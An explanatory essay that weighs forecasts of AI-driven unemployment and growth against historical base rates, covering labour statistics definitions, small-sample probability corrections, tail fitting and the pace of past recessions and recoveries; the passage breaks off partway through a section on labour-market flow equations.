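# How fast economies change: base rates from past unemployment spikes, productivity booms and output shocks, and what they imply for AI

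## What is being forecast, and what a base rate is

Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree widely about what AI will do to jobs and output in the next several years. One way to judge their forecasts is to compare them with how far and how fast unemployment, productivity and output moved in past recessions, wars and technological changes, and how often such moves occurred. This record shows how unusual a predicted change would be, and so how much evidence a forecaster should want before believing it, though it can't settle what a new technology will do.

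### The competing claims

The best-known high forecast for unemployment comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He also described a possible world in which the economy grows 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats the warning about entry-level jobs and his earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible.

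Amodei's emphasis has shifted back and forth since then. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei described automation in May 2026 as multiplying what each worker produces, then argued again a month later that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market and would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory and Amodei can both be right, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but a 2026 without a noticeable rise in unemployment leaves less time for the rise he forecast.

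Some economic models allow output to grow far faster than it ever has in the American record. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more output pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and the ideas raise output again, so growth keeps accelerating. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a more restrained model that leaves out most of this feedback. Its extreme scenario still has AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, with GDP growing 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. Its modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to either scenario.

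The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is near the bottom of the range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For instance, if AI affected 5% of all work by value and cut the cost of that work by 13%, the economy-wide gain would be about 0.65%. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of efficiency defined below, by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

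US GDP has grown about 3% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Compared with that, the claims range from a change that would be hard to notice to growth several times faster than normal. Checking them against history means asking how often unemployment has climbed to 10% or more within five years, whether a rich country has ever sustained 10% growth, and whether the productivity gains from earlier technologies make a gain of a tenth of a point plausible.

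### What the measures count

Some of these claims sound alike but have different meanings. "A fifth of people have no job" differs from "unemployment is 20%", because many adults without jobs are retired, studying or caring for family and are not looking for work, so they don't count as unemployed.

The official American definitions are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*. The Bureau counts people without a job in the survey week as unemployed if they could have started work then and had actively searched at some point in the previous four weeks. Answering a job advertisement counts as an active search; reading one does not. (People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as unemployed without searching.) A single hour of paid work in the week is enough to make someone employed. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed,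 and two rates follow:

- Unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labour force × 100
- Labour force participation rate = labour force ÷ adult population × 100

The adult population here means civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Karger and colleagues put US labour force participation at about 62%. With unemployment near 4%, roughly 40% of adults already have no job, so Amodei's "fifth of people" only makes sense as a share of the labour force. The "one in five" of Korinek and colleagues is a share of a still smaller group, workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations.

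Three further measures describe production. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, with price changes removed. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

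A firm that buys every worker a second machine will probably raise its labour productivity, but it raises its TFP only if output grows by more than the extra machines account for.

An invented economy of 1,000 adults illustrates all five measures. Each worker works 1,600 hours a year, and labour receives 60% of income. Over one year, firms install AI systems that increase the capital stock by 5%, and 30 people lose their jobs. Twenty of them look for new work and ten give up.

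| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 600 | 570 | −5% |
| Unemployed | 25 | 45 | +20 people |
| Labour force | 625 | 615 | −10 people |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 7.3% | +3.3 points |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 point |
| Hours worked | 960,000 | 912,000 | −5% |
| Real GDP | $96.0m | $100.8m | +5% |
| Labour productivity | $100.0 per hour | $110.5 per hour | +10.5% |
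| TFP (index) | 100 | 106 | about +6% |

The TFP figure is 5 − (0.6 × −5) − (0.4 × 5) = 6. If prices also rose 3%, GDP in current dollars would have risen about 8%. Real GDP excludes the part of that increase due to higher prices.

The unemployment rate in this example depends heavily on whether the 30 people keep looking for work. If all of them did, it would be 8.8%. If none did, it would be 4.2%, almost unchanged, and the whole loss would show up as lower participation. This is a weakness of any forecast stated only as an unemployment rate. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which ties its proposals to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels, recommends that governments also track participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

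### Points, levels and annualised rates

A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. In the example, unemployment rose from 4.0% to 7.3%, which is an increase of 3.3 percentage points, or 83% of the starting rate. Both figures are correct, but they are easy to confuse.

Confusing levels with growth rates causes more trouble. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. That figure describes the level of GDP, while growth of 15% a year describes how fast the level is changing at that date. Acemoglu's 0.66% is also a change in level, reached over a decade, so it has to be divided by ten to compare it with an annual rate. The distinction matters most over long periods. If AI raised GDP by 8% and then stopped improving, growth would fall back to its old pace and the country would stay 8% richer. A lasting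 change in the growth rate compounds. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 10% doubles in about seven.

American statistics are also easy to misread because agencies usually publish quarterly growth as an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9%. Output per hour rose about 1.2% in those three months and 2.4% over the full year to that quarter. The 2.4% is the relevant figure for judging whether growth has reached 5% a year.

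### How output can boom while jobs disappear

Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour. For small changes, the growth rates therefore add:

growth in output ≈ growth in hours + growth in labour productivity

In the invented economy, output grew 5% even though hours fell 5%, because productivity rose about 10%. (The exact productivity figure is 1.05 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or 10.5%; the approximation becomes less accurate as the changes get bigger.) In the Bureau's figures for American businesses outside farming, output grew 2.7% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, as hours grew 0.4% a year and productivity 2.3%.

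So Amodei's picture of rapid growth alongside mass unemployment is consistent, provided output per hour rises faster than output. A mild version of this has just occurred. In the third quarter of 2026, hours were flat and the whole 4.9% rise in business output came from productivity. Meanwhile, employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026).

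The equation is an accounting identity, though, and does not show causes. Statisticians calculate productivity from their estimates of output and hours, so an error in either one makes productivity wrong too. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters but did not change its estimates of output. Measured productivity rose as a result, although the country had not produced anything more.

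The identity also separates two kinds of job loss. In an ordinary recession, customers buy less, so output and hours both fall, whereas in the AI scenarios output rises while hours fall. Either could cause an unemployment spike of the same size, but recessions may not be a good guide to how job loss from AI would unfold.

### Why speed matters separately from size

Suppose employers in the invented economy permanently eliminate 60 of its 600 jobs, other employers create 60 new ones at the same pace, and each displaced worker needs a year to find and move into a new job. If the losses are spread over thirty years, two people are displaced each year, so about two are out of work at any moment because of them, which adds 0.3 points to the unemployment rate. If the same losses happen over three years, about 20 are out of work at any moment, which adds 3.2 points. In both cases, the displaced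 workers spend a total of 60 person-years out of work.

The fast version is probably worse than this arithmetic suggests. With careers of forty years, about 15 of the 600 workers retire each year. Employers can cut two jobs a year by leaving two retirements unfilled, but to cut twenty they have to lay people off even if they stop hiring young workers. The twenty also compete with one another for openings, so their searches may take longer than a year.

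Farming is the standard example of a huge but slow job loss. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and that the share is now in the low single digits. That shift is larger than any in the AI forecasts above, but it averaged only about a third of a percentage point a year. Amodei concedes that a faster change would not by itself prevent the labour market from eventually recovering, though it would make the transition more painful. He also worries that AI will be able to do the replacement jobs. In that case, the assumption of 60 new openings fails, and slowing the change only postpones the problem. Anthropic's framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from an enduring fall in the demand for human labour, and it describes its policies as ways to gain time.

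### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point for a forecast. Speed and size both matter, so the outcome has to specify both. A forecaster can count the cases in which "unemployment rises by at least four points within two years", but can't count cases of "mass unemployment" because the phrase gives no threshold or time period.

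The choice of reference class can greatly change the base rate. Suppose a country has 80 years of data and ten recessions, and unemployment rose by four points or more in two of them. The base rate is 20% among recessions and 2.5% among calendar years, counting only the year in which each rise began. A forecaster who knows that a recession has started would use the first rate, and one who knows nothing about the year ahead would use the second. For growth, the choice is which countries to include. A poor country can grow very fast by adopting methods developed elsewhere, but a frontier economy already uses the most productive methods known and has nobody to copy. Fast growth in poor countries is therefore weak evidence about how fast the United States could grow.

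The obvious reference class for AI is general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. These have often taken decades to change national statistics. Karger and colleagues found that economists relied on this pattern, and on historical base rates generally, when they forecast growth close to recent trends despite expecting large advances in AI. The median respondent in every group surveyed, including AI company employees, expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast 3.5% growth and 55% labor force participation for 2050.

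Amodei replies, in effect, that AI doesn't belong in this reference class. He argues that earlier machines took over a narrow range of human abilities and left people room to move into other work, whereas AI covers most cognitive abilities at once, improves faster, and has its gaps closed within months. If he is right, past recoveries are evidence about a different kind of event. The argument is serious, but it doesn't make the historical record useless. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. History provides at least some evidence about how economies respond to a powerful new technology.

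A forecaster using that evidence first turns the historical series into a probability for a change of stated size and speed, then works out what a given AI scenario requires and whether anything comparable has happened. The forecaster considers how far AI's differences from earlier technologies justify moving away from the base rate only after these two steps. Finally, the forecaster watches new data for movements too large to be ordinary noise and revises the probability when they appear.

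## Turning a historical series into a probability

A forecaster can turn a historical series into a probability in six steps:

1. Fix the outcome and its threshold, and name the data series that will settle the question.
2. Fix the window, meaning how quickly the change has to happen.
3. Choose the countries and years.
4. Count how many chances the outcome had to occur (n) and how many times it did (k).
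5. Correct the frequency k/n for the small number of cases.
6. Convert the result to the forecast horizon.

The first three steps are choices, and the other three are arithmetic. The forecaster should make the choices before counting, because someone who already knows the data can easily set a threshold that just includes or just excludes a famous case.

A bet on US unemployment shows how much the first step involves. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) sets out the terms. Vasco Grilo, who writes on catastrophic risk, will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the average of the monthly unemployment rates for 2027 is above 8%. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. The terms specify the series, the year, the averaging method and the threshold, but when a reader asked in September 2025 what would happen if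 data were missing, the two had not discussed it. A month later a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting October's figures, so the official average for 2025 covers only eleven months.

### Counting rises in US unemployment since 1948

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* gives annual average unemployment rates through 2025, and the Bureau's *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* gives them for 1948 to 1954. Together they provide 78 annual averages and 77 year-to-year changes. The averages range from 2.9% in 1953 to 9.7% in 1982.

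Unemployment rose by at least one percentage point in 14 of the 77 changes. It rose by at least two points in seven of them, ending in 1949, 1954, 1958, 1975, 1982, 2009 and 2020. It rose by four points or more only once, from 3.7% in 2019 to 8.1% in 2020.

One of the 14 qualifies only because of rounding. The published rate rose from 4.9% in 1970 to 5.9% in 1971, but dividing the Bureau's count of unemployed people by its count of the labour force gives a rise of 0.9994 points. Dropping one case in 14 hardly changes the frequency, but if the single four-point rise were dropped for the same reason, its frequency would fall to zero.

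| Rise in one year | Cases in 77 changes | Raw frequency | Corrected frequency | At least once in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point or more | 14 | 18.2% | 18.6% | 64% |
| 2 points or more | 7 | 9.1% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 4 points or more | 1 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 9% |

### Correcting for small numbers

The corrected column uses the Jeffreys correction, which adds half a case and half a non-case to the record:

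p = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

For the four-point rise, this is 1.5 ÷ 78, or 1.9%. The correction raises the estimate for the rarest outcome by almost half and barely changes the others. It also gives an event that has never happened a probability above zero.

The half comes from an assumption about p made before seeing any data. An older correction, Laplace's rule of succession, gives (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) and assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this makes a true probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed. The Jeffreys assumption puts more weight near 0 and 1, so the range from 0 to 0.0001 has a starting probability of 0.6%, compared with 0.01% under Laplace's.

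An estimate based on one case is very uncertain even after correction, and a single number doesn't show this. The usual textbook method for a 95% interval, the Wald interval, gives −1.2% to 3.8% a year for the four-point rise, but a probability can't be negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this method is unreliable far more often than textbooks suggest. For small samples they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval here runs from about 0.1% to 6% a year, or roughly 1% to 26% over five years, compared with the table's single estimate of 9%.

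The correction does worse with events that have never happened, because it gives them all the same probability, however extreme they are. No annual rise since 1948 has reached five points, so a five-point rise gets 0.5 ÷ 78, or 0.6% a year. A fifty-point rise also gets 0.6%, though it is far less likely. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes this problem to the starting probability. Before any observations, both Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys correction give an event a 50% chance in its first year, even when the forecaster has good reason to think it is rare. The essay's remedy is to base a lower starting probability on similar past events.

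### From one year to five

An outcome happens at least once in five years unless all five years pass without it. If each year has the same probability p, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^5

For a two-point rise, that is 1 − 0.904^5, or about 40%. Multiplying 9.6% by five gives 48%, which is too high because it counts a period with two such rises twice.

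Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up time, so Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a different conversion in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. Under their formula, which doesn't depend on this choice, if S events occurred in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). For the three thresholds in the table, it gives 61%, 40% and 12%, so the choice of correction matters only for the rarest outcome.

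Both conversions assume that the underlying rate stays constant, which the American record gives reason to doubt. The Cleveland Fed's *Recessions and the Trend in the US Unemployment Rate* (2021) contrasts the frequent recessions before 1983 with the long expansions since. Nine of the 35 changes through 1983 were rises of one point or more, compared with five of the 42 since. The five-year probability of such a rise is 78% based on the earlier period alone and 50% based on the later one. But the two largest rises in the whole series, in 2009 and 2020, both came in the later, calmer period.

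The level of unemployment also affects the chance of a rise. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, unemployment has climbed significantly within three years of every low point except those in 2020 and 2023. In the annual data, a rise of two points or more followed four of the 21 years in which unemployment averaged 4.5% or less, but only three of the other 56. This gap is only suggestive, and raising the cut-off to 5% changes the first figure to four in 28. Unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a forecaster might reasonably choose a probability somewhat above the table's 40%.

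The formula does well on average despite these problems. The record contains 73 stretches of five consecutive changes. A rise of at least one point occurred in 70% of them, at least two points in 41%, and at least four points in 7%. These shares are close to the 64%, 40% and 9% in the table. Assuming independence therefore causes little error for a forecaster who knows nothing about the coming years, but more for one who knows that a recession has just begun or ended.

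### How the definition changes the answer

"Unemployment reaches 10%" can mean several things, with very different base rates. No annual average since 1948 has reached 10%, but the monthly rate was above 10% for most of a year in 1982 and 1983 and reached 10.0% in October 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 14.8% in April 2020, and it stayed above 10% through July, though the average for that year was only 8.1%.

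The monthly unemployment rate comes in two versions, one of which is adjusted to remove regular seasonal changes. For January 2023, the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026) lists an unadjusted national rate of 3.9%. The adjusted rate was 3.5%. A gap of that size could affect whether a month near 10% counts as having reached 10%.

The choice of years has an even larger effect. All six annual averages from 1935 to 1940 are above 14% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*. The 1941 average was 9.9%, just under the threshold, according to the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1940 to date*. (These figures cover people aged 14 and over, while later ones start at 16.) Unemployment had peaked by 1935, at 24.9%, the figure Morris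 (2020) cites for comparison in *Coronavirus could put 47 million people out of work, says the Fed*. Counting the whole Depression would therefore add most of a decade with unemployment at 10% or more.

| What counts as reaching 10% | Cases | Years | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average, 1948–2025 | 0 | 78 | 3% |
| Any month, one case per episode, 1948–2025 | 3 | 78 | 20% |
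| Annual average, every year counted, 1935–2025 | 6 | 91 | 31% |
| Annual average, one case per episode, 1935–2025 | 1 | 91 | 8% |

All four rows use the Jeffreys correction and the same conversion to five years, but their results differ by a factor of ten. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment could refer to a bad month or a bad year, and the base rate for a bad month is more than six times as high as for a bad year.

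The 31% in the third row is misleading because the formula treats the six years from 1935 to 1940 as independent events, which they were not. The fourth row is better but still flawed, because the series begins in the middle of the Depression. When a forecaster has chosen a period that begins with an event, Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that event out, since its presence was guaranteed. Their formula then gives 5%.

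A fixed threshold, such as 10% unemployment, also doesn't account for the starting rate. Unemployment would have to rise 5.9 points to go from 4.1% to an annual average of 10%. Since 1948, the largest rise in the annual average within five years was five points, from 4.6% in 2006 and 2007 to 9.6% in 2010.

### Overlapping windows and repeated cases

Longer windows can make a small record look large because they can count the same episode more than once. Suppose the outcome is a rise of at least four points from a starting year to any of the next five years. Of the 73 starting years with five full years after them, five qualify: 2005, 2006, 2007, 2018 and 2019. These five cases come from only two episodes, since the first three all capture the climb that ended in 2010 and the last two both capture the rise in 2020.

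If the forecaster instead cuts the record into five-year windows that don't overlap, only 14 or 15 remain, and exactly one qualifies whichever year the first window begins. The corrected probability changes little, from 7% with overlapping windows to 9% with 15 separate ones, but the 95% interval becomes much wider. Treating all 73 overlapping windows as independent gives an interval of about 3% to 14%, while the 15 separate windows give about 1% to 27%.

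The same caution applies to single years. The 14 annual rises of at least one point include two pairs of consecutive years, 1970–71 and 2008–09. Counting each pair as one episode leaves 12. Treating 1980 and 1982 as one episode too, on the view that unemployment was climbing throughout, leaves 11. Using 12 episodes instead of 14 rises lowers the five-year probability from 64% to 58%.

The right count depends on the question. A government planning its unemployment benefit spending wants to know how many years unemployment will stay high, so it should count years. A forecaster asking whether a spike will begin should count episodes. Counting both also shows whether the evidence comes from many episodes or one long one.

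Lengthening the window can also add new cases. Only 2020 meets the test of a four-point rise in unemployment in one year. If the window is two years, the rise from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.3% in 2009 also counts. Including both episodes raises the chance that one begins in the next five years from 9% to 15%.

### Pooling countries

One way to get more cases is to add countries. Twenty countries observed for 77 years give 1,540 country-years, and some of them will have had spikes that the United States has not. Countries often go through the same shock together, however, as they did in 2008 and 2020. If m countries have outcomes with an average correlation of ρ in any year, T years of data are worth roughly this many independent observations:

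T × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 1,540 country-years contain about as much information as 147 independent ones, less than twice what the American record alone provides. With a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent would be about 530. The forecaster can allow for this correlation by counting a worldwide shock once, or by checking how much the answer changes when one shock is left out.

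The added countries also have to resemble the one in the forecast. Employment law, benefits and the treatment of temporary layoffs affect how far measured unemployment rises when output falls. In 2020, American statisticians counted workers on temporary layoff as unemployed, while many European workers in similar positions stayed on the payroll through government schemes and were counted as employed. A pooled frequency describes the average country in the pool, so a forecaster studying the United States should give more weight to the countries most like it.

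### Fitting a tail

Counting can't distinguish 15% unemployment from 50% if neither has happened in the period. A fitted curve can, because it extends the pattern among the highest observed values to values nobody has seen. The usual choice is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level x is:

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m sets the scale and α, the tail index, sets how fast the probability falls as the threshold rises. With α = 8, doubling the threshold makes an event 256 times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the probability plotted against the threshold is a straight line with slope −α.

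*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) describes how to fit one. Grilo ranks the years from worst to best, finds the share of years at or above each value, and fits a straight line to the logarithms to get m and α. Grilo repeats this using only the two highest values, then the three highest, and so on until every year is included.

Grilo also applied the method to annual US unemployment from 1948 to 2023, to estimate the yearly chance of unemployment of at least 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The points bent downwards on the logarithmic graph, so the highest rates were rarer than a straight line through all the data would imply. Grilo argued that the highest values should count most when predicting extremes, which favours the lower estimates. He expected advanced AI to raise the true probability, but suspected that many people who work on global catastrophic risks overestimate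 the chance of massive unemployment.

Applying the same method to the eight highest annual averages in the Bureau's table gives about a 2% chance each year of an average of at least 10%, or roughly 10% over five years. The five-year figure is three times the 3% from counting, for the same event and years. For an average of at least 25%, the fit gives about one in 65,000 a year, or one in 85,000 using the published rates, which the Bureau rounds to one decimal place. Rounding alone moves the estimate by 30%, so its details deserve little trust.

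The bigger problem is that the fit leaves out the 1930s, because its data begin in 1948. If the one-in-65,000 figure were right, a century would have less than a 0.2% chance of containing even one year as bad as the worst of the Depression, yet the last hundred years include one. A forecaster might argue for leaving out the earlier data because deposit insurance and modern central banking have made another Depression less likely. That may be true, but AI might also change the economy enough to make old data a poor guide.

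The fit also treats each year as a separate draw, but the eight highest averages came from only four episodes: 1975, 1982–83, 2009–12 and 2020. Nor do the data guarantee that the line stays straight between 9.7% and 25%. In a comment on the pandemic analysis, Joshua Blake asked why a Pareto distribution was appropriate, since a version with a cut-off had fitted similar data well and gave much lower probabilities for extremes. Grilo replied that the Pareto was only worth considering, and agreed that tail results are sensitive to such assumptions. In that analysis, the estimated annual chance of extinction was 0.08% with one choice of how many years to include and effectively zero with only the two worst years.

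A commenter on Grilo's unemployment estimates argued that he should have given the historical data much less weight, because no past year contained AI systems more capable than people. Grilo replied that people have been automating tasks for a long time while unemployment stayed low, and that advanced AI could continue that trend. He would give little weight to a guess by someone working on AI safety, but might set his own estimates aside for a detailed quantitative model. He also expects AI to eventually do almost all work while measured unemployment stays negligible, because hardly anyone will be looking for a job.

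The first part of this reply assumes that AI will behave like earlier automation, which is the point in dispute. The last part is stronger, but it means the base rate covers only job losses that leave people looking for work.

Grilo bet Manheim that unemployment would not average above 8% in 2027. At the two-to-one odds they agreed, Grilo expects to gain only if the chance of it averaging above 8% is below one in three. The annual average has been above 8% in eight of 78 years, or 10%. To get there from 2025's 4.3%, it would have to rise more than 3.7 points in two years, which happened in three of 76 overlapping two-year periods, or 4%. Both rates are well below one in three, but Manheim thought the odds were close to fair, citing an expectation that advanced AI would arrive soon and pessimism about US economic policy. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, agreed with Grilo about 2027 but thought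 2029 could be different. When Grilo offered the same odds for 2029, Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on unemployment.

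## How fast unemployment rises in recessions

The largest post-war rise in annual US unemployment was five percentage points within five years. That is much smaller than the rise in the Depression and some more recent rises in Europe. The table compares the largest American rises with five European ones.

| Episode | Start | High point | Rise in points | Duration | Points per year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
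| US, 1929–33 | 3.2% | 24.9% | 21.7 | 4 years | 5.4 | Collapse in demand, bank failures |
| US, 1973–75 | 4.6% | 9.0% | 4.4 | 19 months | 2.8 | Oil prices, tighter monetary policy |
| US, 1979–82 | 5.6% | 10.8% | 5.2 | 42 months | 1.5 | High interest rates to reduce inflation |
| US, 2006–09 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 5.6 | 36 months | 1.9 | Housing and financial crisis |
| US, 2020 | 3.5% | 14.8% | 11.3 | 2 months | 68 | Pandemic |
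| Finland, 1990–94 | 3% | 17% | 13 | 4 years | 3.4 | Banking crisis, lost Soviet trade |
| Sweden, 1990–93 | 2% | 9% | 7 | 3 years | 2.5 | Banking and property crash |
| Spain, 2007–13 | 8% | 26% | 18 | 6 years | 3.0 | Construction and credit bust |
| Greece, 2008–13 | 8% | 28% | 20 | 5 years | 3.9 | Government debt crisis |
| East Germany, 1990–92 | near 0% | 15% | 15 | about 2½ years | about 6 | Reunification |

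The dates for the three American rises between 1973 and 2009 come from Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson's *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (2019). The rows for those rises and for 2020 use monthly rates. The other rows use annual averages, and the European levels are rounded to whole numbers.

These speeds depend on how each rise is dated and measured. When several months tie for the lowest unemployment rate, Dupraz and colleagues pick the first, so the rise that ended in 2009 starts in October 2006. Unemployment was still 4.4% in May 2007, and starting there would give 2.3 points a year instead of 1.9. Annual averages give 1.8 points a year for the 1973–75 rise instead of 2.8. The figure of 68 points a year for 2020 is an annualised rate, and unemployment could not have kept rising anywhere near that fast for a year.

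The Depression figures are the least certain of the American ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated them in the 1940s from various sources and has no monthly figures for the Depression years. According to a US government table, *Employment Status of the Civilian Population*, unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to 8.7% in 1930 and 15.9% in 1931. These annual increases of 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points were both larger than any since 1948.

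### East Germany after 1990

East Germany had almost no open unemployment under communism, because the state guaranteed jobs. In July 1990, a currency union with West Germany converted East German wages into Deutschmarks one to one, and unions and employers soon agreed on large raises towards western pay. Firms with old machinery and unpopular products now had to pay their workers in a strong currency while competing with western goods. Many of their customers in eastern Europe could no longer afford their products.

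East German employment fell by about a third between 1989 and 1992, from nearly ten million. This was a proportionally larger and faster fall than in the American Depression, when non-farm payroll employment fell 24.3% in four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession*. Yet registered unemployment in East Germany averaged only about 15% in 1992. Many of the people who lost jobs retired early, entered training or public job schemes, or moved or commuted to the west, and none of them counted as unemployed. Comparing only unemployment rates would therefore make East Germany's job losses look much smaller than those of the American Depression.

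### The usual pace of rises and recoveries

The episodes in the table are extremes. To measure the usual pace, Dupraz and colleagues wrote an algorithm that divides monthly US unemployment from January 1948 to February 2020 into rises and falls. It starts by treating the first month as a possible low. If unemployment drops below that level, the later month becomes the possible low. If unemployment first climbs more than 1.5 points above it, the algorithm confirms the low and searches for a high in the same way. It therefore ignores small reversals, such as the 0.6-point fall in 1980–81, which is too small to split the rise of 1979–82 in two.

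The algorithm finds ten rises and ten falls, and any threshold between 0.8 and 1.5 points gives the same ones. The average swing in either direction was about 3.7 points. Rises took 27 months on average and falls took 59. Unemployment rose by an average of 1.9 points a year and fell by 0.9, a difference that chance would rarely produce. (Dividing 3.7 points by 27 months gives only about 1.6 points a year. The 1.9 is higher because it averages the speeds of the ten rises, so a short, sharp one counts as much as a long one.)

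US unemployment was 4% in November 2026 (Associated Press, *November jobs report*, 2026). An average rise of 3.7 points would take it to 7.7%. If it rose 1.9 points a year, it would reach 10% in just over three years.

Dupraz and colleagues tested whether the size of one swing in unemployment predicts the size of the next. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose, it later fell by about 1.1 extra points, but the size of a fall did not predict the size of the next rise. Milton Friedman had compared this pattern to a string glued along the underside of a board, which returns to the board after someone plucks it downwards. A long expansion is therefore no reason to expect an unusually bad recession, and the three longest expansions between 1948 and 2000 were all followed by fairly mild recessions. However, ten cases are too few to be sure of this, and low unemployment may still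 make a rise more likely without making it larger.

Unemployment changes at a more consistent pace in recoveries than in recessions. In *The Inexorable Recoveries of Unemployment*, Hall and Kudlyak (2022) found that unemployment fell by about a tenth of its level each year in the ten completed US recoveries between 1949 and 2020, so a rate of 10% would fall to about 9% after a year. Their estimates range from 7% to 11% a year depending on the method, and recoveries were similar in most of the other countries they studied.

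The recovery from the 2020 recession was far faster, with unemployment down to 3.9% by December 2021. Hall and Kudlyak attribute this to temporary layoffs, which left many of the unemployed with jobs to return to. That makes 2020 a poor guide to what would happen if employers eliminated jobs permanently.

If unemployment falls by a tenth of its level each year, it takes about six and a half years to halve, whether it starts at 10% or 20%. But no post-war American recovery has started near 20%, and the data don't firmly establish that the fall is proportional. Hall and Kudlyak described it as a steady 0.55 percentage points a year in an early version of a companion paper, which Yoe (2020) summarises in *The consistency of economic recoveries over the 1949–2019 period*. In their later tests, the proportional version fitted better than a straight line in only five of the ten recoveries. The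 two versions differ little at ordinary unemployment rates, but at 0.55 points a year, unemployment would take about 18 years to fall from 20% to 10%.

### Layoffs, hiring and the flow equation

The unemployment rate changes because people move in and out of unemployment, and these movements are large even in good years. About 20 million Americans lose their jobs in a normal year, according to Hall and Kudlyak (2020), in *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession*. A simple equation describes the monthly change:

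change in u = s(1 − u) − f·u

Here u is the unemployment rate. The separation rate, s, is the share of workers who lose or leave a job for unemployment each month, and the job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at:

u = s ÷ (s + f)

With s = 1.2% and f = 27%, unemployment settles at 1.2 ÷ 28.2, or about 4.3%. At that level, about 1.15% of the labour force enters unemployment each month and the same share leaves it.

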